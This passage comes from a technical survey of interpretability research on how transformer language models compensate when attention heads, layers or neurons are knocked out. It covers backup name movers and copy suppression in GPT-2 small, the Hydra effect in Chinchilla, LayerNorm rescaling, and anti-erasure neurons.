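The remainder is the total minus the contributions of all the heads. The columns may not add up exactly because of rounding.

Knocking out the three primary heads removed a contribution of 2.52, but the total fell by only 0.28, so the rest of the model made up more than 2.2. The eight backup heads nearly tripled their contribution, but their gain of 1.1 was only about half of this compensation. The other 133 heads gained about 1.2, and their combined contribution changed from reducing the model's preference for the right name to increasing it.

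The backups respond gradually as name movers are removed. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers one at a time and measured how much removing a single backup then increased the loss. The average increase was 0.046 with all the name movers in place, 0.059 with one gone, 0.083 with two gone and 0.102 with all three gone. For random heads, it stayed near 0.01. The backups also responded steadily when Gong and colleagues weakened the name movers in steps of a quarter instead of removing them.

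The size of the backups' output vectors grew by only 15% on average, but their contribution to the answer nearly tripled. Most of the change must therefore be in the vectors' direction, which depends on what the heads copy. For example, head 10.6 already attended to the right name in the intact model but contributed only 0.07 to the logit difference. After the knockout, it contributed 0.21.

Joint knockouts show how much the model relies on the backups. Removing the three name movers causes a loss of 0.28, and removing the eight backups from the intact model causes a loss of 0.30. Removing all eleven heads together causes a loss of 1.30, which is 1.9 times the 0.67 that Gong and colleagues got by adding up the losses from removing each head alone. For random sets of the same size, the joint loss was close to the sum of the separate losses.

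Treating each group as one component gives an interaction of 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72. Erasure could also make the interaction positive, but the joint knockout raises the loss from 0.28 to 1.30, which suggests backup.

Without these eleven heads, the logit difference is still 1.27, and the model prefers the right name on 71% of prompts. Before the backups were removed, they supplied 1.68 of the remaining 2.29, so removing them should have left about 0.6. Other parts of the model must have compensated a second time.

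Gong and colleagues also removed the name movers with the eight backups frozen. This caused a further drop of 0.57, which confirms that the backups' response helps to maintain the answer. The drop is only about half the earlier 1.1 increase in the backups' direct contribution, presumably because the heads that weren't frozen made up some of the loss.

The responses of heads other than the eight backups also matter. Gong and colleagues froze the eight heads whose output sizes varied most closely with those of the name movers from prompt to prompt. Only three of these were on the original list of backups, yet freezing the set caused a drop of 1.97. As in the toy systems, freezing does not distinguish a component that starts to help from one that stops interfering, and this set could include both.

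### Copy suppression

The negative name movers are the clearest case of heads that compensate for the removal of other heads by suppressing the correct answer less. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what they do, mainly by studying head 10.7 on ordinary web text. When GPT-2 small reads "All's fair in love and", its earlier layers already favour "love" as the next word, copying it from the prompt. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. McDougall and colleagues call this effect copy suppression, and it occurs when earlier components predict a token that already appears in the text.

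In the name task, the copied token is the right answer. The name movers raise the logit of "Mary", which causes 10.7 and 11.10 to attend to "Mary" and cancel part of the increase, though not enough to change the model's top choice. Without the name movers, the negative heads have no strong prediction of "Mary" to suppress, so they subtract much less. This is erasure, like component C in the toy system, and removing the negative heads also raises the output, as the test for erasure requires. Wang and colleagues found that in the isolated circuit, with one negative head already removed, removing the other raised the logit difference by 0.8 to 0.9.

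Much of the evidence for copy suppression comes directly from the weights of head 10.7. For each token in the vocabulary, McDougall and colleagues calculated how the head would change the logits if it attended to that token alone. For 84.7% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten that the head suppressed most. They then calculated which token the head would attend to if the residual stream held a prediction of a given token. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, it was that same token. On real text, when the head attended substantially to a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed 78% of the time.

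McDougall and colleagues also tested how much of head 10.7's behaviour copy suppression explains. They removed everything the head does except lower the logits of tokens it attends to, and they kept that effect only for the 5% of tokens in the text that the model was predicting most strongly at that point. What remained preserved 76.9% of the original head's direct effect on the model's output probabilities.

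This percentage depends on the method. The explained share is 45% when measured by the average absolute change in prediction error. When McDougall and colleagues forced the head to choose where to attend using only the predicted tokens, it kept 25% of its effect, or 61% after they allowed for related words and adjusted the attention to each token. Partial versions of the main test also preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads, so a high score is not unique to copy suppression, though head 10.7 scored higher than any other head they tested.

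To connect copy suppression with self-repair, McDougall and colleagues replaced the input that the negative heads receive from the name movers with values from prompts about three unrelated people. The difference between the negative heads' attention to "Mary" and to "John" fell to 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10, so their preference for "Mary" comes almost entirely from the name movers.

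McDougall and colleagues then removed the name movers and compared the direct contribution of every later component before and after. A component's share of the repair is

share = its own change ÷ the sum of the changes in all later components.

The two negative heads together account for 39%. They are among the 133 other heads in the table, which helps explain why that group gained so much. If the same share applied to the prompts that Gong and colleagues used, the negative heads would account for roughly 0.9 of the group's gain of 1.2.

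McDougall and colleagues found from the weights that when the name movers copy a name, their output makes the negative heads attend to it more and the backups attend to it less. Without the name movers, the backups therefore attend more to "Mary" and copy it. This fits the finding that the backups' contribution changes far more than the size of their output.

It is less clear which part of the name movers' output suppresses the backups. When McDougall and colleagues removed only the part that raises the logit of "Mary" from the backups' input, most backups contributed about as much as before. The signal must therefore be in the rest of the output, which the researchers could not interpret. This other part was also slightly more important than the "Mary" part in directing the attention of head 10.7, so copy suppression in its simplest form does not fully explain the negative heads either.

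### Whether "backup" is a fixed role

McDougall and colleagues define backup heads as heads that respond to the removal of another head by imitating it. This definition doesn't cover what these heads do when no head has been removed. Even on the name prompts, they contribute 0.57 in the intact model. It would be hard to tell from knockouts alone which group is the backup, since removing the eight backup heads causes a drop of 0.30 and removing the three name movers causes a drop of 0.28. The name movers look like the primary heads because their direct effect is much larger.

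On other text, the backups contribute even without a knockout. Wang and colleagues gave the model sequences of 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens, so that it could predict the second half by copying the first. Most of the name movers and backups raised the logit of the right token, while the negative heads lowered it. The backups may therefore generally copy tokens that earlier heads have not already copied. If so, removing the name movers creates a situation that also arises in normal use, although neither experiment shows how often.

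Which heads count as backups also depends on how researchers look for them. Gong and colleagues made a new list without knocking out any heads. They looked for heads that attend to the right name from the final position and generally copy names, and ranked them by their direct contribution in the intact model. The top three were the three known name movers. They classed five of the weaker heads as backups, including three from the original list and two others, 11.1 and 11.6. When they knocked out the name movers as a check, the direct contribution of these five grew by 0.19 on average, compared with 0.05 for similar heads in the same layers.

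Head 11.10 cancels part of the name movers' contribution, but it can also act as a backup for 10.7, the other negative head. Normally 10.7 has already weakened the prediction of a copied token by the time 11.10 acts, so 11.10 has less to suppress. When McDougall and colleagues removed 10.7, the prediction remained strong and 11.10 often suppressed it instead.

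## Layer knockouts in Chinchilla 7B: the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues found backup heads in one small model on one task, and could not say whether other models compensate in the same way. The following year, McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind came across compensation in a model more than 50 times as large. While trying to automate knockout studies, they became interested in how the network's computation changed as they removed parts of it. They therefore measured every layer in two ways, by its direct effect in the intact model and by knockout, and compared the results.

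### Two measures for every layer

The model belongs to DeepMind's Chinchilla family and has 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. McGrath and colleagues tested it on 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements originally meant for testing methods that edit a model's knowledge. Each statement consists of a subject, a relation and an object. The prompts included the subject and relation, and the model had to supply the object. For example, "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" should continue with "baseball".

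All the measurements concern the last position in the prompt and the token that the intact model ranks first there. McGrath and colleagues measured the direct effect of each attention and MLP layer on that token's logit. They then knocked out the layers one at a time, replacing the layer's output with its output on each of 15 other prompts from the dataset, and averaged the resulting changes in the logit.

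Averaging the changes is different from inserting the average output once. Each of the 15 outputs comes from a real prompt, but their average may be a vector that the layer never produces.

For most prompts and layers, the effect of a knockout was smaller than the layer's direct effect, contrary to what McGrath and colleagues had expected. The two measures were also only weakly correlated, so a layer's direct contribution to the answer was a poor predictor of how much the model would lose without it. The exception was late in the network, where few layers remain to respond to a knockout.

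The early layers were an exception. They had almost no direct effect but a large knockout effect, as one would expect of layers whose output later layers use.

### Finding the layers that react

A small knockout effect shows that something compensated, but it doesn't show where. To find out, McGrath and colleagues recorded every layer's direct effect in the intact run, knocked out one layer, and recorded the direct effects again. Information in a transformer flows only forwards, so the layers before the removed one give the same output in both runs. The removed layer's own contribution falls to about zero. Any other difference must come from a later layer whose output changed in response to the knockout.

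In one of their detailed examples, McGrath and colleagues knocked out attention layer 18, which had a large direct effect. Attention layer 20 then contributed much more than it had in the intact run, while the other attention layers barely changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. They admit that the comparison is loose, because sometimes only one head grows in importance, and on average the model still performs worse than before the knockout.

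Several of the later MLP layers, by contrast, lowered the top token's logit in the intact run and lowered it by less after the knockout. McGrath and colleagues interpret the lowering as erasure of what the attention layers have added.

Notably few attention layers reacted. McGrath and colleagues describe the layers of language models as loosely coupled, and point to a similar result from 2016, when Veit, Wilber and Belongie found that layers in image classifiers often do not depend on one another. But an attention layer whose direct effect stays the same may still depend on what the removed layer supplied. Layer 20 could be replacing that information as well as the missing contribution to the logit, which would make the other layers look unaffected. McGrath and colleagues say that only knocking out several layers at once could settle this, and they leave that to later work.

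### The compensatory effect

To go beyond examples, McGrath and colleagues added up the reactions of all later layers. For a knockout of one layer,

compensatory effect = sum of ΔDE over later attention layers + sum of ΔDE over later MLP layers,

where ΔDE is a layer's direct effect after the knockout minus its direct effect before. If the removed layer is an attention layer, the second sum starts with the MLP layer that immediately follows it.

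Suppose an attention layer adds 1.0 to the logit of the top token. If we remove the layer, a later attention layer's contribution rises from 0.2 to 0.6, and the combined contribution of the later MLP layers rises from −0.8 to −0.5. The compensatory effect is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1.0. This calculation ignores the final normalisation.

McGrath and colleagues calculated the compensatory effect for every layer and prompt. For each layer, they plotted this against the direct effect, with one point per prompt, and fitted a straight line. The line's slope estimates how much of a lost contribution later layers restore. The share of variance the line explains measures how closely the compensation follows the size of the loss from prompt to prompt. This share can be high even when most of the loss remains. If later layers restored exactly a tenth of the loss on every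 prompt, the line would explain 100% of the variance.

The fit was best for attention layer 23, where the line explained 92% of the variance. The slope, rather than the fit, measures how much of the reduction in the logit the model recovered. It was below one for every attention layer past layer 13, so the compensation was incomplete. At the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, McGrath and colleagues estimate that the later layers together restored about 70% of that reduction.

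The relationship was weak at both ends of the network. Early attention layers contribute almost nothing directly, so there is little to restore. The last few attention layers have hardly any layers after them that could restore their contribution.

### A later layer doing more, or erasing less

The 70% combines changes in later attention layers with reduced erasure by MLP layers, and their shares change with depth. When McGrath and colleagues removed early layers, the attention changes made up much more of the response. By layer 22, the response of the MLP layers tracked the lost contribution considerably better. At layer 23, almost the whole response came from MLP layers erasing less.

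McGrath and colleagues attribute the study's best-known figure, the 92% at layer 23, to the Hydra effect, but hardly any of the response there fits their original description of the effect, in which one attention layer takes over from another. The MLP layers were not acting as a reserve, because they were already active in the intact run, suppressing the answer.

The two reactions lead to different conclusions about the removed layer. If another attention layer took over, the model had a second way of producing the answer. If the MLP layers just stopped erasing, the removed layer's direct effect overstated its importance, because those MLP layers had been erasing part of its contribution. The small knockout effect is then the better measure of the layer's net contribution.

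Dividing the response into attention and MLP layers only roughly separates backup from reduced suppression, because an attention layer's contribution is the sum of its heads' contributions. The negative name movers in GPT-2 small are attention heads, so if they suppressed less, a measurement of whole layers would show attention layers contributing more. Layer 20 in Chinchilla might contain a backup head, a head that suppressed less, or both. McGrath and colleagues did not look inside the layers, but name this as the next step.

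Erasure also complicates two other common methods. Some researchers interpret a layer by multiplying its output by the unembedding matrix and seeing which tokens it favours. This is misleading if a later layer routinely removes part of that output. Others interpret MLP neurons by looking at the inputs that activate them. A neuron that erases responds to the network's intermediate prediction, so the texts that activate it may have nothing obvious in common.

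McGrath and colleagues also warn that the more important components are more likely to be robust to a knockout, which is a problem for automated searches that rank components by knockout effect.

### Later tests on newer models

The Chinchilla results come from one model and one kind of prompt, and McGrath and colleagues removed only whole layers. They did not know how often the Hydra effect occurs on ordinary text, whether text length matters, or whether the same heads compensate each time. Rushing and Nanda studied the first question by knocking out single heads in several other models, and found that the amount of repair varied too much to give a general figure such as 70%.

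Researchers have mostly tested parts of the result on newer models, using different measures. Of these parts, erasure has the broadest support. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for erasure in intact models by comparing the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. If each layer built on the one before, the vectors of neighbouring layers should have a similarity of zero or more.

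The similarity between one layer and the next was negative in five of the seven families of open models examined (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2). Over about 100,000 tokens of text, it averaged around −0.2, and for some pairs it reached −0.4. These values are large for vectors with thousands of entries. If two such vectors in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model were random and independent, a similarity below −0.1 would be a six-standard-deviation event. For layers further apart, the similarity was not negative on average.

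The opposition came mostly from MLP layers, whose outputs pointed partly against those of both the previous MLP layer and the previous attention layer. The outputs of attention layers tended to point in similar directions. In Chinchilla, too, MLP layers rather than attention layers do the erasing, but they are late layers, whereas Patrawala and colleagues found the effect mainly in the first two thirds of each model. This difference may arise because McGrath and colleagues tracked a single logit, while cosine similarity covers everything a layer adds, including material that doesn't affect the prediction of the next token.

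The two layers' outputs could point in opposite directions because both layers are responding to something earlier, rather than because the second is reacting to the first. Patrawala and colleagues tested this by changing how much of one layer's output reached the next, from none of it to double the normal amount. The opposition grew almost in proportion to that amount. When they removed the output completely, the similarity often became positive, most strongly in the early layers, which means the next layer was adding some of what was missing. So a layer that erases part of the previous layer's output in the intact run may replace part of it after a knockout, and the two reactions that McGrath and colleagues distinguished can occur in the same layer. Patrawala and colleagues add that such extreme changes never occur in normal use, and that the replacement may be a separate mechanism.

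The erasure is also selective. Patrawala and colleagues approximated each layer by a linear function and found that it cancelled many of the strongest directions in the previous layer's output almost exactly and amplified others by about half. They suggest, but did not test, that one layer produces several interpretations and the next removes the wrong ones. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, a layer might produce hundreds, thousands and millions as interpretations, and the next might use the surrounding digits to remove two of them.

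Some evidence comes from outside language models. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) measured compensation in an image model by removing its blocks in pairs and in groups. It compared these removals with disturbances of the same size and in the same place, but unrelated to what the block had computed. Compensation depended on the content of the removed block, not on the size of the disturbance, which counts against the idea that any large enough disturbance would produce it. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) skipped, repeated and swapped layers in models that make predictions from tables of data. Performance typically dropped and then recovered over the following layers, but in one model, TabPFN(2.5), it usually did not recover after a change to an early layer.

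### Whether anything switches on

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that later components oppose a component even when the network is intact, and that compensation is the release of this opposition when the component is knocked out, rather than a response to damage. They point out that a knockout compares only two states, with and without the component, so it can't distinguish a part that switches on after a loss from one that responds in proportion to its input.

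They therefore changed the input in steps. They had four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, judge statements true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed only in the fact asserted. The facts came from a source with 1,209 records, which is also the number of Chinchilla prompts, so the two studies may have used largely the same facts. In each model, Ahmad and colleagues found one or two neurons that accounted for slightly more than half of the preference for the right verdict. They then set these neurons to a series of values on a scale λ, where 1 is the normal value and −1 is the value on the other statement in the pair. At 0, halfway between, the neurons no longer distinguish true from false.

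At each step they measured how much various later units contributed to the right verdict. If a unit responds in proportion, its contribution should follow a straight line,

contribution = own + γλ,

where "own" is what the unit contributes when the signal is gone and γ is the slope. With a negative γ, the unit contributes more as the signal weakens. A unit that switches on would instead stay flat until the signal fell below some level and then rise.

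Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at 1, 0 and −1, then checked them at the half steps, where the typical error was 9% of the unit's range. They acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit equally well. The linear fit is also consistent with the approximately linear compensation found in the Chinchilla study.

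This is good evidence against a sudden switch, at least for this task and for units that Ahmad and colleagues chose for weights that favour or suppress truth-related words. It is weaker evidence that all compensation is released opposition. With γ = −2, a unit whose "own" value is 0 erases, while a unit whose "own" value is 2 acts as a backup. Both have the same slope, so, as in the toy systems, they can be distinguished only by their contributions in the intact run.

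Many of the units opposed the right verdict in the intact run, but others were inert. The name task in GPT-2 small raises the same difficulty. Ahmad and colleagues report that seven of the ten heads they could test follow the law, all with negative slopes, and conclude that the backup behaviour is a release of something already active. But only two heads in that circuit are negative name movers, and the eight backups together already favoured the right name before any knockout. In a head that already favoured the right name, a negative slope means that it helps more when the name movers are gone, not that it worked against them before.

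### Dropout and other explanations from training

It is puzzling that a network learns to compensate for a missing layer. McGrath and colleagues observe that nobody removes layers in ordinary use, so protection against their removal looks like a waste of parameters.

Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout causes compensation, because training with it favors networks that spread their work over several components. But the Hydra effect appeared in Chinchilla, which DeepMind trained without dropout and without the related techniques that skip whole layers at random, which would have prepared it most directly for a layer knockout. McGrath and colleagues say that this disproves the hypothesis, but it shows only that compensation can arise without dropout. Dropout may still have played a part in GPT-2 small, whose design includes it.

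The results of Patrawala and colleagues make dropout look even less likely as a general cause of erasure. Only GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi showed no opposition between neighbouring layers, and they note that both designs include dropout. They suggest a connection only tentatively, and two families are too few to establish one. GPT-2 small also has heads that suppress what earlier heads have copied, so a model can have erasure even if whole neighbouring layers do not oppose each other.

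McGrath and colleagues instead propose "natural dropout", in which updates during training occasionally break a component. A network that can manage without that component would have an advantage, even though the finished model never needs the protection. They stress that this is a conjecture, which they did not test. It could explain why a later attention layer takes over, but it isn't needed to explain why MLP layers erase less when there is less to erase. At layer 23, where the MLP layers account for nearly the whole response, the open question is why the network adds something and then removes part of it.

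Patrawala and colleagues examined checkpoints of OLMo 7B from different stages of training. After 5% of training, neighbouring layers showed no consistent opposition. By 21%, consistent opposition had appeared in the middle of the network, and it then grew stronger and spread to more layers. The model therefore learns to erase, and continued training strengthens the erasure, which suggests that it isn't only a waste of capacity.

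*Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) looks for the cause of the Hydra effect in the hierarchical structure of the process that generates the training data. It tracks how the effect emerges in toy models alongside induction heads and function vectors, which are internal vectors that encode the task a prompt calls for. On this account, compensation doesn't require dropout or accidental breakage. Rushing and Nanda also allow that self-repair may be a by-product of other mechanisms, in which case there would be no reason to look for a benefit in surviving knockouts.

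## Knocking out single attention heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda knocked out single attention heads in several families of models to test whether self-repair occurs on ordinary text as well as on the narrow tasks used in earlier studies.

### Self-repair across a million tokens

Their main example is Pythia-1B, an openly available model with one billion parameters. They ran it on a million tokens of The Pile, the text collection it was trained on. They repeated the experiment with other sizes of Pythia, two sizes of GPT-2 and Llama-7B, using less text for some models. At every token, they measured each head's direct effect on the logit of the token that came next, whereas the Chinchilla study had tracked the token the model ranked first. They then knocked out each head separately, replacing its output with its output on an unrelated piece of text.

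They define self-repair as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect.

The replacement comes from unrelated text, so it rarely favours the right token, and the head's new direct effect is close to zero. The second term is therefore roughly minus the original direct effect. In the paper's example, a direct effect of 0.5 and a fall of 0.2 give a self-repair of −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

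The result can also be negative. For a head that normally raises the right token's logit, this means that removing the head lowers the logit by more than the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage, because later components perform worse without the head's output. If the head normally lowers the right token's logit, however, a negative value means repair, because the rest of the model pushes the logit back down.

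In Pythia-1B, removing a head often hurt the model's predictions less than the head's direct effect would suggest. This was true even of some heads in the last layer, which is surprising because no component comes after them. Even the last MLP layer can't react to these heads, because Pythia-1B computes each layer's attention and MLP parts in parallel from the same input.

Most heads have a sizeable direct effect on only a few tokens, so an average over all tokens would be mostly noise. When comparing models, Rushing and Nanda therefore kept, for each head, only the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. On these tokens, they found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of every model. The repair was usually partial, leaving a small but noticeable loss.

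Because of this selection, these results describe each head when it is most influential. They are also of little use for understanding heads that supply intermediate results to other components, since such heads may have no direct effect to restore. Rushing and Nanda call this focus on direct effects a strong limitation of their work.

Self-repair also varies widely from token to token, which the averages do not show. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 individual tokens for each of several heads in Pythia-410M. Heads 22.11 and 20.6 showed self-repair on average, but on some tokens there was almost none. On others it exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing a head that supported the right token raised that token's logit. An average repair of 60% could thus come from a mixture of tokens with no repair and tokens with more than 100%.

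For head 20.14, the change in the logit had no clear relation to the direct effect, even though the direct effect was sometimes large. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the model may compensate for this head almost completely. Single heads gave results as untidy as those in the Chinchilla study, which removed whole layers. Rushing and Nanda had suspected that this drastic change caused the weak correlations in that study. They concluded that self-repair is unlikely to follow a simple rule or have a single explanation.

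### Repair by the final normalisation

When a last-layer head is knocked out, the repair comes from the normalisation that follows the last layer. The calculations in earlier sections mostly held the normalisation's scaling factor fixed, but a knockout changes the residual stream and therefore the factor the model divides it by.

Let S be this number in the intact run and S′ its value after the knockout. In the simplest case, the removed head is in the last layer and no other component changes. The right token's logit then becomes

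new logit = (S/S′) × (old logit + ΔDE),

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect, measured with the original S. Subtracting the old logit gives the formula that Rushing and Nanda derive:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × old logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE.

The first term is the amplification of the original logit. The second is the loss of the head's contribution, which the new scaling also amplifies slightly.

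Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30, and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has changed its output. A 2% change in scale can offset more than half of the drop because it applies to the whole logit, which is 30 times as large as the head's contribution.

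The ratio exceeds 1 when the knockout shortens the residual stream. Suppose the stream has length 10, the head's output has length 1, and the cosine similarity between them is 0.25. Without the head, the squared length of the stream is 100 − 2 × 10 × 1 × 0.25 + 1 = 96, so its length is about 9.8 and the ratio is 1.02. Rushing and Nanda expect such overlap to be common, especially when a head strongly favours the right token, because other components probably favour it too. An unrelated replacement is unlikely to point in the same direction and restore the lost length.

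This kind of repair multiplies all the logits by the same positive number, which changes the model's probabilities but not the order of the logits. When the ratio is 1.02, for example, a gap of 10 between two logits widens by 0.2. Normalisation can therefore restore some of the probability of an answer that still ranks first, but it can't return an answer to first place once the knockout has pushed it into second.

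The amount of rescaling depends partly on the replacement value. Rushing and Nanda tested head 11.2 in Pythia-160M, again on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The ratio was above 1 on 91% of these tokens when the replacement was output from unrelated text, 99% when it was the head's average output, and 100% when it was zero.

For another head in the same layer, setting the output to zero sometimes raised the right token's logit, even though the head had been supporting that token. Removing a last-layer head can shorten the stream by around 5%. In the example above, the remaining 14.5 would become 14.5 ÷ 0.95 = 15.3, more than the original 15. But zero isn't always so extreme. For one last-layer head in GPT-2 small, all three replacements changed the scale by similar amounts.

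Rushing and Nanda estimated how much normalisation contributes to self-repair in general by adding up the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLP layers, then attributing the rest of the self-repair to normalisation. By this estimate, normalisation restored about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, across many layers of the models they tested.

Rushing and Nanda describe this figure as a sign that the effect exists rather than a precise measurement. Dividing the repair by the direct effect on each token produces extreme values, so they used only the top 2% of tokens and capped each percentage between 0 and 100. The caps hide cases where normalisation made the loss worse (below 0) or restored more than the whole direct effect (above 100). They say the cases above 100 are frequent enough to allow a different reading of the result, in which normalisation outweighs the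 head's direct effect on 30% of tokens.

The paper is also inconsistent about what the 30% is a percentage of. The calculation divides by the head's direct effect, but elsewhere Rushing and Nanda describe the result as 30% of self-repair. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and the total repair is 0.3, then a contribution of 0.15 from normalisation is 30% of the direct effect but 50% of the repair.

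*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) provides separate evidence that normalisation can't be ignored. It compares two measures of a head's direct effect, one that treats the final scaling as fixed and one that uses ablation. The two differed by about half of the measured effect on average in the original model, but agreed exactly in a version fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm. The average difference counts errors in both directions, so we can't tell from it how much of the difference is repair.

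Researchers can prevent this kind of repair by freezing the scaling factor during a knockout. When Gong and colleagues did so, the backup heads for the name task stood out more clearly from other heads, so normalisation does not explain them. In Ahmad and colleagues' study of true and false statements, scaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the response in the neurons they examined most closely. Some of those neurons switched from opposing the right verdict to supporting it, which no positive scaling factor could cause.

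But Ahmad and colleagues replaced a neuron's value with its value on the opposite statement, which doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream and in some of their tests lengthened it. They accept that deleting a component tends to shorten the stream, and that their 4.5% figure doesn't apply to such cases.

### Neurons that stop erasing

McGrath and colleagues had traced part of the compensation in Chinchilla to MLP layers that erased less after a knockout. Rushing and Nanda looked for the individual neurons responsible and called the mechanism anti-erasure. It requires the neuron to respond to the removed component. If the neuron and the component were instead both responding to something earlier in the network, the neuron would keep erasing after the knockout.

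They found the pattern by knocking out head 10.11 in Pythia-160M, whose output passes into the last MLP layer. They selected the 2% of tokens on which that layer repaired the most, and for each token picked the neuron whose contribution increased the most. That neuron typically lowered the right token's logit in the intact run, and lowered it less after the knockout.

The MLP layer as a whole nearly always supported the right token. A researcher who measured only the layer's total would see this support increase, but not that some of its neurons were interfering less, and may therefore mistake anti-erasure for backup.

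A few neurons can account for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, Rushing and Nanda knocked out head 30.8 and examined the last MLP layer, which has 11,008 neurons. On more than 40% of the selected tokens, the most helpful neuron alone restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect. They also found large contributions from a few neurons in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M.

Different neurons do this on different tokens. For head 10.11 in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda took the 2% of tokens where the head was repaired most and listed the ten most helpful neurons for each. No neuron was on the list for more than 16% of these tokens. Rushing and Nanda suggest a connection with "suppression neurons", which other researchers had found to lower the probability of groups of related words. Such a neuron would help with repair only when the removed head had been raising the probability of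 a word in that neuron's group.

Selecting neurons this way tends to make the pattern look stronger. The largest increase among thousands of neurons will often be substantial even if most of the changes are noise, and choosing by increase favours neurons that started low. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 60% of the neurons barely change. The changes in the other 40% mostly cancel out but are considerable in total, so a few top neurons can appear to restore more than the whole layer does.

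In three of the four models, most of the top neurons were erasing in the intact run. In Llama-7B, typically only the top-ranked neuron was. The results show that anti-erasure contributes to self-repair on ordinary text, but they don't measure how much of the total it explains.

### Whether the knockout creates the repair

Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that models were repairing themselves on purpose. The normalisation result made them more doubtful, because the repair that comes from normalisation is a side effect of the arithmetic. A knockout can produce a combination of activations that no input would cause and that training has not prepared the model for, so other cases of self-repair might also turn out to be uninteresting effects of this abnormal state. They recommend interventions that keep the model closer to normal operation, for example by freezing normalisation or by not replacing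 activations with zero.

Ahmad and colleagues roughly measured how far knockouts depart from normal operation in GPT-2 small. Researchers often knock out a head by replacing its output with its average, because this seems a mild change. The study took pairs of name prompts in which the two names were swapped, and compared a name mover head's average output with its values on the two prompts. The average lay outside the range between those values for 8% of pairs for head 9.9 and 40% for head 9.6. A value outside the range for one pair may still be normal on other prompts, so these figures do not show how often the average is abnormal.

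But the near-linear response of later neurons in their main experiment suggests that compensation doesn't require abnormal values. Compensation appeared while the main neurons' values were between those for the two opposite statements, where it should have been absent if only abnormal values caused it, and levelled off beyond that range. However, the rest of the network was still processing the original statement, so the combination of activations may have been unusual even when each neuron's value was not.

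The compensation also depends on which component is removed. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads in GPT-2 small for those whose removal disturbed the model about as much as removing the name movers. They tested whether knocking out these matched sets would reveal the same backup heads. The matched sets scored 0.40 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with about 0.94 for the name movers. If the compensation were a general reaction to damage, the scores would have been more similar.

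The erasure that knockouts reduce certainly isn't an artefact, because Patrawala and colleagues observed it between neighbouring layers of intact models. A neuron that subtracts less when there is less to subtract is behaving normally. If there is an artefact, it is the interpretation of this smaller subtraction as a response to damage.

Ahmad and colleagues found that the neurons that compensated in their four models also did so in versions not yet trained to follow instructions, so the compensation must have developed during the original training. In Qwen, these neurons restored 22 to 27% of the lost preference for the right verdict before instruction training and 9 to 10% after it. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that when GPT-2 small receives extra training on the name task, the repair of head 9.9 grows roughly linearly at first and later changes abruptly.

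Neither result shows that training rewards self-repair, because a side effect can also develop and grow during training. For the second result, the study measures repair in logits, so the measured repair could increase simply because the head itself contributes more.

### Refining a guess layer by layer

Rushing and Nanda also consider whether self-repair follows from the way models normally make predictions. Under the iterative inference hypothesis, the residual stream holds an estimate of the final answer, and many components act to reduce its remaining error. Several heads may be able to do the same job, and the first to receive the relevant signal does it.

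In the name task, an early component would signal that a name needs to be copied. A name mover would copy it and probably add a signal that the job is done. If a researcher removed the name mover, the signal to copy would remain without the signal that the job is done, so a later head would copy the name instead. The model would not need a separate mechanism to handle missing heads.

Models appear to build up their answers gradually, since the logits often move towards their final values over several layers and a model can remain fairly accurate without its last layer. The backup name movers also copy names on other text when no head is missing, which suggests that they normally share a function with the name movers.

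Rushing and Nanda tested whether the name movers and the backup heads respond to the same signal by giving the backups the residual stream that the name movers normally receive. The backups began to copy names, as the hypothesis predicts. But replacing the input this way is equivalent to setting every attention head and MLP layer between the two groups to zero, so their objection that knockouts put the model in an abnormal state could also be raised against this experiment.

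They also added a head's output back into its own input to test whether it would signal the head to stop contributing. For head 21.1 in GPT-2 Medium, the direct effect fell, and it fell further when they added three or five times the output. Other heads contributed more when given the same test, and some showed a mixture of both responses, so attention heads do not generally treat their own output as a signal to stop.

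Ahmad and colleagues found a possible route for such a signal in GPT-2 small. They compared the direction of the name movers' output with the weights of ten later heads. The more closely this direction matched a head's query weights, which determine what kind of token the head attends to, the more strongly the head responded to changes in the name movers (rank correlation 0.82). They found no such relationship for the key weights, which determine which tokens match the query, or the value weights, which determine what the head copies from those tokens.

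This suggests that the name movers mainly affect where later heads attend, as they would need to if they signaled that the name had already been copied. However, the sample is only ten heads, and head 10.7, which suppresses copied names, responded about seven times as strongly as any other. Much of the name movers' influence therefore affects suppression of the name rather than the backup heads that could copy it.

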